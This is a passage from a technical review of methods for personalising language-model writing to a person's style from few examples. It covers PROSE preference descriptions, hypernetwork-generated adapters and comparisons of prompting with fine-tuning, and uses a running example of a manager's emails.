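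Because every threshold is above zero, PROSE also drops preferences that the other texts neither support nor contradict. Suppose the manager later turns down an invitation and gives no reason. None of the earlier emails declines anything, so "Give no reason when declining" would score 0 against each of them, and PROSE would drop it. Anyone using the method on varied emails could avoid this by dropping only preferences with negative scores, though this would make the description longer.

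### How much each step added

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Each simulated user supplied five demonstrations, one at a time, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. They adapted CIPHER to learn from the same demonstrations instead of edits. The table shows how well the new texts followed the hidden lists, averaged over the four models.

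| Version | PPCM | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| No preferences | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, retrieving one description | 0.14 | 40% |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE with no draft to compare | 0.65 | 58% |
| PROSE with one draft and one revision | 0.76 | 62% |
| PROSE with one draft and up to five revisions | 0.98 | 70% |
| PROSE without verification | 1.02 | 71% |
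| Full PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| True list | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE leads CIPHER by 33 points, and about 21 of those come from better prompts. The new prompts produced much longer preference descriptions. For summaries with GPT-4o, CIPHER's descriptions averaged 61 characters with its own prompts and 314 with PROSE's. Someone who wants a quick improvement could start by asking for a specific list of commands that covers small quirks as well as general tone.

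Iterative refinement added 14.8 points in total. Giving the model a draft to compare with the person's text added 3.8, allowing more than one revision added 7.8, and writing a new draft after each revision added 3.2. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained the most, about 21 points, while GPT-4o gained about 11. A single comparison with a draft didn't help GPT-4o, so its whole gain came from repeating the process.

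Refinement raised the descriptions' average similarity to the hidden lists only from 1.32 to 1.49 on the scale from 0 to 4, which is still between "slightly similar" and "moderately similar". The texts improved more than the descriptions did, so a description can evidently be useful without closely resembling the user's own list.

Trial-Error-Explain, a prompting method from Cho and colleagues, keeps the failed drafts and their explanations in the prompt, whereas PROSE keeps only the conclusions. PROSE's output is shorter and easier to read, but a conclusion such as "use an informal tone" doesn't show which phrases were too formal.

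### Why verification changed so little

Dropping the unsupported components raised the score by only 1.7 points. Each of the two scores has a standard error of about two points, so a single difference of this size could easily be due to chance. However, the gain appeared in seven of the eight combinations of model and task.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues examined the logs and found that the step did remove the right kind of component. Some of the removed components were irrelevant, such as "be concise and direct", and others fitted only one passage, such as "include metric prefixes explicitly". But removing them hardly affected the output, because a model is usually fairly concise and direct anyway, and an instruction about metric prefixes has no effect on a text without measurements. PPCM checks only the true preferences, and few of the removed components contradicted them.

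Verification shortened the descriptions. With Qwen2.5-72B, the average length of those for summaries fell from 937 characters to 628. Shorter descriptions use fewer tokens and are easier for a person to check.

I expect the verification step to matter more for the manager than for a simulated user. When GPT-4o plays the user, it displays its listed preferences in every text, so verification has few exceptions to catch. But the manager numbered the items in one email and not in another. If the system kept "number the things you ask for", it might write the refusal of a meeting as a numbered list, and the manager would notice at once.

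The order of the components had a larger effect than verification. Sorting them by length before merging them lowered performance by 11% on average compared with keeping the model's original order. The researchers take this as a sign that a description works best in the model's own words, and cite earlier findings that models are sensitive to the order of items in a list. They don't report trying other orders, so the cause could be something specific to sorting by length. A manager who edits the description should probably change individual lines without reordering the rest.

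### Listing symptoms instead of naming the form

The typical failure is to list separate features when the actual preference is for a single form. In the run where the hidden preference was for tweets, the first description mentioned brevity and emojis. The second added hashtags, the third limited them to one or two, and the fifth added ampersands "for brevity". After five revisions, the list covered most of what makes a text look like a tweet but never included the word "tweet".

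This doesn't happen every time. For a user whose summaries were podcasts, the second description already included "a podcast or broadcast format". For a user who liked old-time radio, the method began with "vivid imagery", then reached "a radio broadcast" at the fourth step and "a classic radio broadcast" at the fifth.

The design of the loop probably contributes to the problem. Each comparison shows the model particular differences, such as a missing hashtag. Its instructions are to make as few changes as possible, which discourages large changes like replacing five items with "write a tweet". Splitting the description into components afterwards also favours small features.

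The manager's list has the same weakness. "Leave out greetings and thanks" and "sign with one initial" could both result from writing to close colleagues as if continuing a conversation. For the next email to Priya, either description would work equally well. For a first email to a new supplier, following the list would produce something rude, whereas it would at least be clear that "write as if continuing a conversation" doesn't apply. It would be simple to try ending the loop with one more question, asking the model what kind of text or situation would explain all the remaining components at once. The model can then test its answer as usual, by writing a draft from it.

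### What the description costs and saves

Full PROSE scored about 12 points higher than the single-pass version with the same prompts, but used 5.87 times as many prompt tokens and 6.07 times as many generated tokens. Each revision needs another draft, another comparison and another split into components. Verification then scores each component against each retrieved text, so fifteen components and three earlier emails require 45 scores.

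Once the description is written, including it in a prompt takes about a tenth of the tokens that the demonstrations would take. In PLUME, the demonstrations came to more than 6,000 characters, while GPT-4o's final descriptions averaged 447 characters for summaries and 532 for emails.

For short emails the saving is small. Suppose inferring the manager's description takes 50,000 tokens, and using it saves 400 tokens per draft. The manager would have to write 125 emails to save as many tokens as the inference used. With long reports as demonstrations, the saving per draft could be 20 times as large, although each round of revision would also use more tokens. A manager with five short emails therefore has less reason to infer a description to save tokens than to have one they can read and correct.

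### Turning a style vector into an instruction

PROSE starts from the text, whereas Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, start from a style embedding. They train a decoder to turn the embedding into an instruction. A language model that follows the instruction should produce text with a similar embedding.

To train the decoder, they needed texts whose correct description was already known. Human writing doesn't come with one, so they worked backwards from the instructions:

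1. GPT-4o proposed style features in 26 categories, and the researchers removed the duplicates. This left 1,010 features, such as "use short, punchy words" and "use antithesis for effect".
2. They combined between one and ten features at random into each instruction.
3. Three language models followed these instructions while answering 300,000 questions from Reddit, StackExchange and Yahoo Answers. This produced 1.8 million answers.
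4. A separate model converted each answer into a style embedding.
5. The decoder learned to reproduce the instruction from the embedding alone. It consists of a small trained network, which converts the embedding into 20 token-like vectors, and a frozen language model, which reads those vectors and writes the instruction.

The decoder never receives the text itself, so it has less opportunity to mix the text's subject matter with its author's style. Kim and Jurgens inspected a random sample of its instructions and found no traces of the text's content.

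On new answers, the decoder's instructions were closer to the true ones than any of the alternatives were, as measured by word overlap, meaning and a judge model's rating. More surprisingly, the obvious method of showing a language model the text and asking it to describe the style scored below an instruction picked at random from the data set, with all three prompts tested.

The random instructions had an advantage, since they came from the same list of features and had the same form as the correct answers. But one of the three prompts also specified that form, and its descriptions still did worse than the random instructions. The model writing the descriptions was fairly small (eight billion parameters) and was given only one text at a time. So the result is a good reason to distrust a small model's first description of a single email, but weaker evidence against a strong model that compares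 several.

The decoder also worked on human writing, which it had not trained on. Texts written from its instructions were closer in style to the human answers than texts from methods that gave the model the human answer to imitate. Style distance improved by 26.1%, and the same trend appeared with LUAR and another embedding not used in training.

For the manager, the main limitation is the range of preferences the decoder can describe. It learned from combinations of 1,010 features, all in answers to questions posted online. It may well produce "use short, punchy words", but it is unlikely to produce "sign with one initial" unless the list included something similar. PROSE has no fixed list, so it can infer such a habit from the first email that shows it.

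### Using the description to correct a draft

The methods so far replace the person's texts with a description. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) uses both the texts and a description. Its method, SP-Refine, gives the model four of the person's texts and has it fill in a form with 28 aspects of style, including sentence length, hedging, opening moves and use of lists. Each entry needs a quotation as evidence, and most also state what to avoid. If the texts don't show an aspect, the model has to note that.

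The model then writes a draft from the four texts without using the form. It revises the draft using both the form and the texts, scores the result on five aspects of style, and revises once more to improve the weakest aspect.

Patel and colleagues tested this on 8,834 abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. SP-Refine scored higher on word overlap than a standard prompt with the same four texts in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. Writing from the form alone scored lower than SP-Refine in all 27. The form loses the person's wording but preserves layout well. On reviews, two of the three models matched the person's formatting much better when they wrote from the form alone.

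Most of SP-Refine's gain came from its first draft, which doesn't use the form. A single call produces this draft by asking the model to identify the person's style silently, write, and check the result against the samples. With DeepSeek, the later revisions reduced word overlap in eight of nine comparisons. On DeepSeek's reviews, however, they raised the judge's style rating from 2.47 to 2.69 out of 5, almost entirely by fixing the format. A person whose drafts already have the right layout could skip the form and use the single call.

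The forms can be specific. One predicted that an abstract the model had not seen would have 24-word sentences and use the phrase "In this paper". The abstract did use the phrase, and its sentences averaged 25.5 words. The same form included an instruction to avoid personal pronouns, but the author wrote "we propose". Another form predicted a numbered list, but the person gave suggestions in running text. PROSE's check against other texts might have caught such a mistake if one of those texts showed the exception.

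### How stable the descriptions are

A description can also score well because the test resembles the method. In *PersonalBench*, a model wrote blog posts from a style profile that it had extracted from up to ten of a blogger's posts. A judge then checked the new posts for five traits, which it had also extracted from the blogger's writing. Posts written from a profile showed 54% of the traits. Posts written from five examples showed 43%, as did the bloggers' own posts.

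An imitation can't really be more like the author than the author's own writing is. Both the profile and the list of traits contain the features a language model tends to mention, and a model told to display those features does so more reliably than a person does. On LUAR similarity, which doesn't depend on a description, profiles and examples scored almost the same, at 0.502 and 0.508.

The traits also changed from one attempt to the next. For each of ten authors, the judge extracted a list of five traits three times. The average overlap between two lists for the same author was 0.22, on the measure used for PREDICT's lists in the gridworld, so two lists typically shared one or two traits. The manager could infer the description several times and keep the items that recur. An item that appears only once may still be right, but it is worth checking against the emails before it goes into a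 prompt.

People can correct some of these errors if they see the description. *From Weights to Words* (2026) expresses a model's inferences about a person in plain language and lets the person edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, the edits made predictions of people's later choices more accurate. Choosing a film is very different from writing an email, and the manager may not know that they always put the request first. But they can recognise that "number the things you ask for" is wrong much more easily than they could write the whole list themselves.

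### Training a model to write better descriptions

All of these descriptions except the decoder's come from general-purpose models that weren't trained to write them. *POPI* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the description. A description earns a higher reward if it helps a second model distinguish the responses a person preferred from those they rejected, so it doesn't have to match anyone's idea of a good description.

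*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, on 112,000 cases, and aims to produce descriptions that different models can use. Its tests include choosing the response or product that a person would prefer, which is easier to score than a piece of writing.

A general description may still need adapting to the task. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* learns written instructions for this step without changing any of the models. A model revises the instructions over several rounds, using a small set of task examples that each contain a summary of the user's preferences, a prompt and a response. For emails to a new supplier, the instructions might be to keep the manager's preference for brevity but restore the greeting. The five emails to colleagues contain no evidence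 for that rule, so the system has to learn it from what other people do.

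## Learning from other people first

A learner can first study many other people to learn how their preferences differ and which preferences tend to occur together. It then uses the manager's five emails only to work out where the manager falls among those people. In Bayesian terms, the learner estimates its prior from other people's data, as CAPE does when it uses their profiles to choose questions.

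The methods below learn from the differences between people. The behavioural-cloning agent in the gridworld also trained on other users, but only to act well on average.

### Reward factorisation

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's preferences mix the same few ingredients in different amounts. Their method, PReF, gives person i the reward

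r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ φ_J(x, y)

Each base function φ_j scores a quality of text y, such as formality, and is the same for everyone. The weights λ_i belong to the person and can be negative. The usual preference formula then gives the probability that this person prefers y to y′:

σ(λ_i · d), where d = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)

Nobody has to specify the base functions. PReF learns them from a table A with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses, where an entry is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 otherwise. If the table held exact probabilities instead of single choices, applying the inverse of σ to every entry would give a product ΛᵀΦ, with everyone's weights in Λ and the differences d for every pair in Φ. PReF approximates this in three steps:

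1. Split A into two narrow tables by singular value decomposition, as rough first versions of Λ and Φ.
2. Train a network to predict the entries of Φ from the prompt and responses, so that it can also score texts nobody has judged.
3. Adjust the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

The penalty is there because doubling every base function and halving every weight would leave the predictions unchanged. Without the first step, results varied much more between training runs.

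For a new person the base functions stay fixed. If d_s is the chosen response's scores minus the rejected one's in comparison s, PReF looks for the λ that maximises

Σ_s log σ(λ · d_s) − (β/2)‖λ‖²

This is ordinary logistic regression with a single best answer, and it has only six or eight unknowns in the published experiments.

### Two base functions and two choices

Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth, and β is 1. The manager compares a brief, cold draft with a long, warm one and picks the first. The difference is d = (1, −1), and the best weights are λ = (0.34, −0.34). A liking for brevity and a dislike of warmth explain the choice equally well, so PReF gives them weights of equal size. Asking the same kind of question again would increase the size of both weights but wouldn't show how much each one mattered.

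To choose a better question, PReF measures how much the answers so far have revealed in each direction:

H = Σ_s σ′(λ · d_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI

Here σ′ is the slope of σ, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new pair grows with dᵀH⁻¹d, which is 1.38 for another pair with d = (1, −1) and 2.00 for one with d = (1, 1). The next question should therefore be a choice between a brief, warm draft and a long, cold one. If the manager picks the brief, warm draft, the weights become (0.67, 0), which means brevity matters to them and warmth doesn't. If they pick the long, cold one, the weights become (0, −0.67), which means they dislike warmth and brevity doesn't matter to them.

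The weights only score texts. To produce one, a system can generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest reward, or use the reward to steer a model as it writes.

### The test on 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly in science and engineering, from Harvard and MIT. Volunteers saw two answers to each of 30 prompts and could choose either or neither. PReF selected the first 15 pairs and fitted each volunteer's weights to their choices. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a personalised revision of it. To personalise an answer, the system produced revisions in many styles and kept the one with the highest reward for that volunteer.

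The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, probably because the volunteers varied so much. Some preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The base functions came from 84 simulated users with traits such as "concise" or "formal", and those traits may have left out what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

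The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, one revision style could have beaten GPT-4o for nearly all of them. Choosing revisions with another volunteer's weights would have checked this.

With simulated users, PReF's question selection did as well with 15 comparisons as random questions did with more than 40. A reward model trained on one user alone needed over 500 comparisons.

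### Learning to adapt

PReF fits its weights separately for each new person. Other methods train a network to do the adapting, which is a form of meta-learning. During training, the network receives part of one person's data and predicts the rest, then does the same for the next person.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) applies this to groups. A separate transformer (the type of network behind most language models) takes a few answers with the scores a group gave them, and predicts the group's scores for other answers. In the main tests, the groups were 22 US demographic groups and the people of 14 countries, and each score was the share of a group that chose an answer in an opinion survey. The method beat the best alternative by 7.1% for the demographic groups and 8.4% for the countries. Multiple-choice opinions are very different from writing style, but the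 same design can take an individual's scores.

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a neural process, a network that summarises any number of observations and predicts new ones from the summary. One network, h₁, encodes each comparison. The method averages the codes, so their order doesn't matter, and a second network, h₂, turns the average into a summary z. The reward then depends on both the text and z:

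z = h₂((1/N) × Σ_j h₁(chosen_j, rejected_j)), r(y) = g(y, z)

Accuracy on an artificial task with two types of user rose from 75% with no comparisons to 88% with three and 97% with ten. In another version, the summary adjusts the language model's parameters, so the model can write for the person without a separate reward.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also show why some comparisons are wasted. Suppose the two types are equally common and disagree about a share c of all pairs. A comparison identifies the person's type if the types disagree about it, and otherwise leaves both types equally likely, so the best possible guess after one random comparison is wrong with probability (1 − c)/2. If c is 25%, the chance of a wrong guess is 37.5% after one random comparison and 12% after five. Most people prefer a clear email to a confusing one, so asking the manager to choose between those reveals almost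 nothing specific to the manager.

Results on real people are much weaker than on simulated ones. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on PRISM, a collection of people's preferences among chatbot responses, and on a set of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts. The paper's own method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses a weighted sum like PReF's, but also learns starting weights that one small update should adapt to a new person. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of people it had not trained on.

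| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| LoRe, a weighted sum of base functions | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |

On PRISM, where each person supplied only about three conversations for adaptation, LoRe did worse than a method that ignored the person. LoRe is close to PReF in design, so this result is a reason for caution about PReF's scores with simulated users. Even the best method gained only about one percentage point over a shared reward.

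### From a person's texts to an adapter

All of these methods take judgments as input, either scores (Group Preference Optimization) or comparisons (the others), but the manager has only emails. One could pair each email with a machine-written draft, as DITTO does, and fit PReF's weights to those pairs. However, PReF's base functions come from comparisons between machine-written texts, so they might score a real email inaccurately.

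Some newer methods generate a LoRA adapter from a person's own texts in one pass, using a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights. Earlier systems trained an adapter separately for each user. During training, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from some of a person's texts, the adapted model tries to predict that person's other texts, and the hypernetwork is updated to reduce the prediction errors.

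A person's own texts can show habits that no machine-written draft contains, but comparisons between drafts work better for someone who rambles and wants their emails to be crisp. Training PReF requires many people to judge the same pairs, and such data is so rare that Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gap with simulated judgments. Hypernetworks can learn from existing reviews and posts.

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Profile-to-PEFT, which turns a summary of a person's history and two retrieved texts into an adapter. Generating the adapter takes 0.57 seconds per person, compared with about 20 seconds to train one separately.

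The system in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the manager's situation. It condenses eight of a person's texts, with their tasks, into one embedding. For each matrix in the adapter, a small network reduces the embedding to 16 numbers, which weight 16 learned matrices. Like PReF, the system combines shared components using personal weights, but it applies them to the model's parameters instead of a reward.

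The table shows word overlap with the person's real text (ROUGE-1) for a one-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, on people it had not trained on.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everyone | 33.4 | 26.9 |
| One adapter trained to use examples in the prompt | 33.8 | 26.7 |
| Separate fine-tuning on eight texts | 33.5 | 26.9 |
| Generated adapter | 34.8 | 28.2 |

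The generated adapter scored higher on average than the shared one for 87% of reviewers and 83% of Reddit users, but for only 53% of researchers in a third task, writing paper titles. The gains are small, and fine-tuning consisted of just two updates, so a longer run might have done better. But when Augenstein and colleagues gave the hypernetwork another person's reviews, the score fell from 34.8 to 33.1, below the shared adapter's, so the improvement depended on whose texts the hypernetwork received.

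The hypernetwork in *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a compact record of the person, which it updates as new texts arrive, without rereading the old ones. None of this is practical for a manager working alone, because someone must first train the hypernetwork on thousands of other people.

### People unlike the training pool

Suppose nearly everyone in the training pool who writes tersely also leaves out thanks, but the manager is terse and always thanks people. The learner will tend to drop the thanks, because its estimate of the manager's style shifts towards the nearest type in the pool. If the pool contained a few terse people who say thank you, more of the manager's emails should correct the mistake. If a habit has no base function or equivalent in the adapter's learned matrices, more emails won't help, just as no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

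Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method would underserve an "iconoclastic" user, and they expect that only fine-tuning would help much. Tan and colleagues tested a version of this problem by setting aside the people whose profiles were least like the rest. For randomly chosen people, the adapters generated by Profile-to-PEFT had an average ROUGE-1 of 32.2, compared with 31.0 for putting the whole history in the prompt. For the unusual people, the prompt did better, with 33.4 compared with 32.6 for the adapters.

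The *WASP* experiments repeat this test with a different hypernetwork. Averaging the published ROUGE-1 scores separately for short texts (headlines, titles and tweets) and long texts (abstracts, posts and reviews) shows where the problem is.

| Method | Short, random people | Short, unusual people | Long, random people | Long, unusual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 39.2 | 40.4 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
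| History in the prompt | 40.2 | 44.9 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| Separate fine-tuning | 39.6 | 40.9 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Adapter from WASP | 39.8 | 40.5 | 34.1 | 33.4 |

On short texts, the generated adapter was almost useless for unusual people, while putting their history in the prompt added 4.5 points, mostly on tweets. On long texts, the adapter helped them as much as anyone else. Separate fine-tuning helped them little on short or long texts, so these results don't support the expectation that it is the remedy. However, both studies chose unusual people by embeddings of their profiles, which reflect subject matter as well as style, so they may have left out people with ordinary jobs who write very oddly.

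A hypernetwork can also generate nearly the same adapter for everyone. Xie and colleagues compared adapters generated for different people and found an average cosine similarity of 0.998 for Profile-to-PEFT, compared with 0.572 for their own method. The small differences may still matter, since Profile-to-PEFT's score fell from 32.6 to 30.4 in the original experiments when it received a random user's profile.

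One way to address the problem is to train on a wider range of people. Tan and colleagues found that drawing training users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10 improved results for unusual users. One classification score rose from 0.51 to 0.56. Adding more users without more variety made almost no difference.

Cai and colleagues instead give more weight in training to people whose choices the model predicts badly. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the tenth of new people it predicted worst only from 37.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These figures may be low partly by chance, because the researchers selected the worst tenth by their test results. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. People can also be hard to predict because their choices are inconsistent, and giving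 them more weight then trains the model on noise.

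## Comparing the methods when examples are few

A manager working alone has no pool of other writers to learn from, which leaves putting the five emails in the prompt, inferring a description from them, or training a model on them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared the first two directly, using the same simulated users and writing models. The evidence on training comes from other experiments, with other people and often other models, so comparing it with the first two methods takes more interpretation.

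### Examples against descriptions

On PLUME, the prompt with examples contained at most three of the user's past texts, the same number that PROSE retrieves. Drafts written from this prompt had an average PPCM of 1.37, or 84% on the normalised scale, compared with 40% for CIPHER and 73% for PROSE. Drafts written from both PROSE's description and the examples scored 88%. The table breaks these averages down by writing model. For each model, 0% is its score with no preferences and 100% is its score with the true list of preferences.

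| Writing model | CIPHER | PROSE | Examples | PROSE and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 59% | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

Examples worked about equally well with every model, while PROSE's score rose from 59% with the weakest model to 83% with the strongest. To use a description, a model has to identify a habit, describe it and then follow the description, and a weak model can fail at any step. With GPT-4o, PROSE's small lead over examples (a PPCM of 1.35 against 1.32) is about half its standard error, so the two methods tied. GPT-4o is old, and a current model might write better descriptions, but four models are too few to extend the trend with confidence.

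The gain from combining the two methods came almost entirely from emails, where the average PPCM rose from 1.39 with examples alone to 1.65. On summaries, it went from 1.35 to 1.34. GPT-4o was the only model whose summaries improved. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the description lowered the summary score from 1.42 to 1.23, so a poor description can make results worse even when used with good examples.

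### Form and tone

The results probably differ between PLUME's two tasks because the tasks involve different kinds of preference. Users mostly want summaries in a particular form, such as a screenplay, a podcast or rhyming lines, and emails in a particular manner, such as sarcastic, inquisitive or intensely emotional. With GPT-4o, examples did best where preferences made the strongest demands on structure, as in the set that includes "write in the style of a tweet". PROSE did best where preferences called for a finer sense of tone, as in the set that includes "be sharply critical".

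As described earlier, PROSE is weak on form because it lists hashtags and emojis without saying that the text is a tweet, whereas a pasted tweet shows the whole form. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues don't explain why descriptions do better on tone. A model trained to be courteous may soften the criticism it finds in an example but obey a plain instruction to be harsh. If so, the manager can rely on the five emails for layout and sign-off, but should add an instruction such as "don't soften a refusal".

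Descriptions also have an advantage on PLUME that they wouldn't have in real life. GPT-4o wrote the simulated user's texts from a short list of commands, so a correct description recreates the prompt that produced them. The manager didn't write the emails from such a list, and any description of them leaves something out. Even on PLUME, examples beat PROSE by 11 points on average.

The result reversed on PRELUDE, where the user edits a draft instead of writing separately. For summaries, examples closed only 1% of the gap between no preferences and the true list, while PROSE closed 81%. The paper doesn't explain why. An edited draft may keep so much of the model's writing that it makes a poor example, whereas PROSE compares the text before and after the edit, which shows what the user changed. Whatever the cause, texts that the person wrote from scratch are safer to use as examples.

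The 16 people in the human evaluation preferred the combination of PROSE and examples to examples alone 69.4% of the time, and to CIPHER 91.8% of the time. But they judged how well the writing matched preferences the researchers had assigned, not their own. A participant could recognize that an email was blatantly sarcastic, as the assigned list required, whether or not they would send it themselves. The test covered only four of PLUME's nine preference sets and left out PROSE on its own, so it doesn't show whether people prefer writing based on descriptions or on examples.

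### When training overtakes prompting

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, using the same models and the same examples for both. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that were difficult for models in 2022. They also tested a combination of the two methods, fine-tuning the model on whole prompts that each contained several earlier examples followed by a new one. When the model later answered a question, its prompt again included examples, which it had been trained to use.

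The table shows average accuracy on questions the models had not seen. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy with 150 examples on most tasks, and with 46 to 87 on the other three.

| Method | 2 billion weights, 30 → 150 examples | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 37% → 38% | 57% → 57% | 65% → 64% |
| Fine-tuning | 27% → 51% | 53% → 70% | 63% → 73% |
| Both | 55% → 68% | 69% → 79% | 72% → 82% |

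Bornschein and colleagues write that methods involving fine-tuning often beat prompting with as few as 10 to 100 examples. But on average, fine-tuning alone was still behind prompting at 30 examples and clearly ahead only at 150. The number of examples needed also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy with 30 examples from 53% to 59%, just above prompting. Combining fine-tuning with prompting matched or beat the better of the two methods in almost every setting, but with only three or five examples it was typically no better than prompting.

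Prompting did not improve with the extra 120 examples. Similarly, adding examples beyond two did little for everyday writers. In a separate test of the combination on eight tasks, the first example in the prompt helped most, and the benefit levelled off at around five examples.

They chose the training settings by a method that suits small collections, called prequential evaluation. Applied to the manager's emails, it goes like this:

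1. Have the model predict the first email, and record the loss.
2. Train on that email for a set number of passes.
3. Predict the second email, with the first in the prompt, and record the loss before training on it too.
4. Continue to the fifth email and add up the losses.
5. Repeat with other learning rates and numbers of passes, and keep the settings with the lowest total.

Each email is used for testing before it is used for training, so the manager doesn't have to set aside any of the five as test examples. The total is still noisy, because the early predictions come from a model that has learned almost nothing. The combination was also less sensitive to these settings. With 150 examples, using one fixed choice for every task lowered fine-tuning's score by 4 to 10 points and the combination's by 1 to 3.

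Unlike writing in someone's style, all these tasks have right answers. Two further experiments help show when fine-tuning is worthwhile. One asked for the running parity of a string of twenty digits, a skill the models lacked. The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed around 2% even with 300 examples in its prompt, but reached 100% after fine-tuning on about 100. The other asked for translations from Kurdish and Bemba into English, and fine-tuning made the output slightly worse. The researchers suspect that a model that already writes good English loses some refinement when it is fine-tuned on a few examples. Writing a terse email seems closer to the second case, since the model can already do it and only needs an instruction.

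### Training on an author's complete works

Training can beat prompting by a wide margin when there is far more text per person. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models and 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors, using prompts with 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and notes on the content. For 30 of those authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete published work.

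Readers saw one human and one AI passage beside the author's original and chose the one closer to it in style. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, chose the prompted AI in about 29% of pairs and the fine-tuned AI in 74%. Another 516 readers with college degrees chose them in about 51% and 80%. The writers therefore chose the fine-tuned AI nearly three times as often as the human passage. The published odds ratio of 8.16 makes this preference look larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the ratio: (0.74 / 0.26)² ≈ 8.1. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 experiment on the same question, also found that expert readers' preference for human writing reversed after fine-tuning.

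For 29 of the 30 authors, the fine-tuned AI did better against the human writers than the prompted AI did, by a median of 34 percentage points. However, readers never compared the prompted and fine-tuned passages directly, and two of the three prompted models had no fine-tuned version.

The size of the gain did not depend on how much an author had written, but even the smallest collection was far larger than the manager's five emails, which contain about 400 tokens. Training and generation cost between $25 and $276 per author. At the quoted price of $25 per million tokens, the cheapest case involved about 0.9 million tokens of training. The experiment does not show whether the gain would hold for collections between those two sizes.

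### Splitting the error into parts

*Where Should Learning Live?* provides a way to think about these crossing points. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, consider a system that handles a series of tasks and can choose a different set-up for each, meaning a combination of prompt and adapter. They compare its total loss with that of the best single combination used from the start:

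excess loss = selection regret + family restriction + state effect

- Selection regret is the cost of choosing badly among the set-ups on offer.
- Family restriction is the gap between the best set-up on offer and the best one overall. A system that can only change the prompt may never reach what an adapter could do.
- The state effect is the help or harm from what earlier choices left behind. If AI drafts enter the manager's sent folder and later serve as examples, that is a state effect.

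A small set of options is easier to choose from but may not include a very good one. In a test where Qwen3.5-9B turned questions into database queries, the system could choose among six prompts, four sets of weights, or all 24 combinations. Choosing only among prompts led to less selection regret than choosing among the combinations but more failures overall, because the best prompt was worse than the best combination.

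As tasks accumulate, the bound on selection regret grows more slowly than the loss from using only prompts. If the system learns after each of T tasks how every one of N set-ups would have done, and earlier choices have no lasting effect, its selection regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). Suppose, as an invented example, that the best of the 24 combinations spoils one fewer email in every ten than the best of the six prompts. Choosing from the larger family then adds about 0.31√T to the bound, while staying with prompts spoils 0.1T more emails. The two amounts are equal at about ten emails. Kim and colleagues warn that upper bounds alone don't establish which option performs better, but the pattern fits Bornschein and colleagues' finding that the risk of picking bad training settings matters more when there is little feedback, and the limits of prompting matter more when there is plenty.

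The analysis assumes the prompts and adapters already exist. It doesn't show how to build a good adapter from five emails, which is the harder part of the manager's problem.

### Why studies disagree

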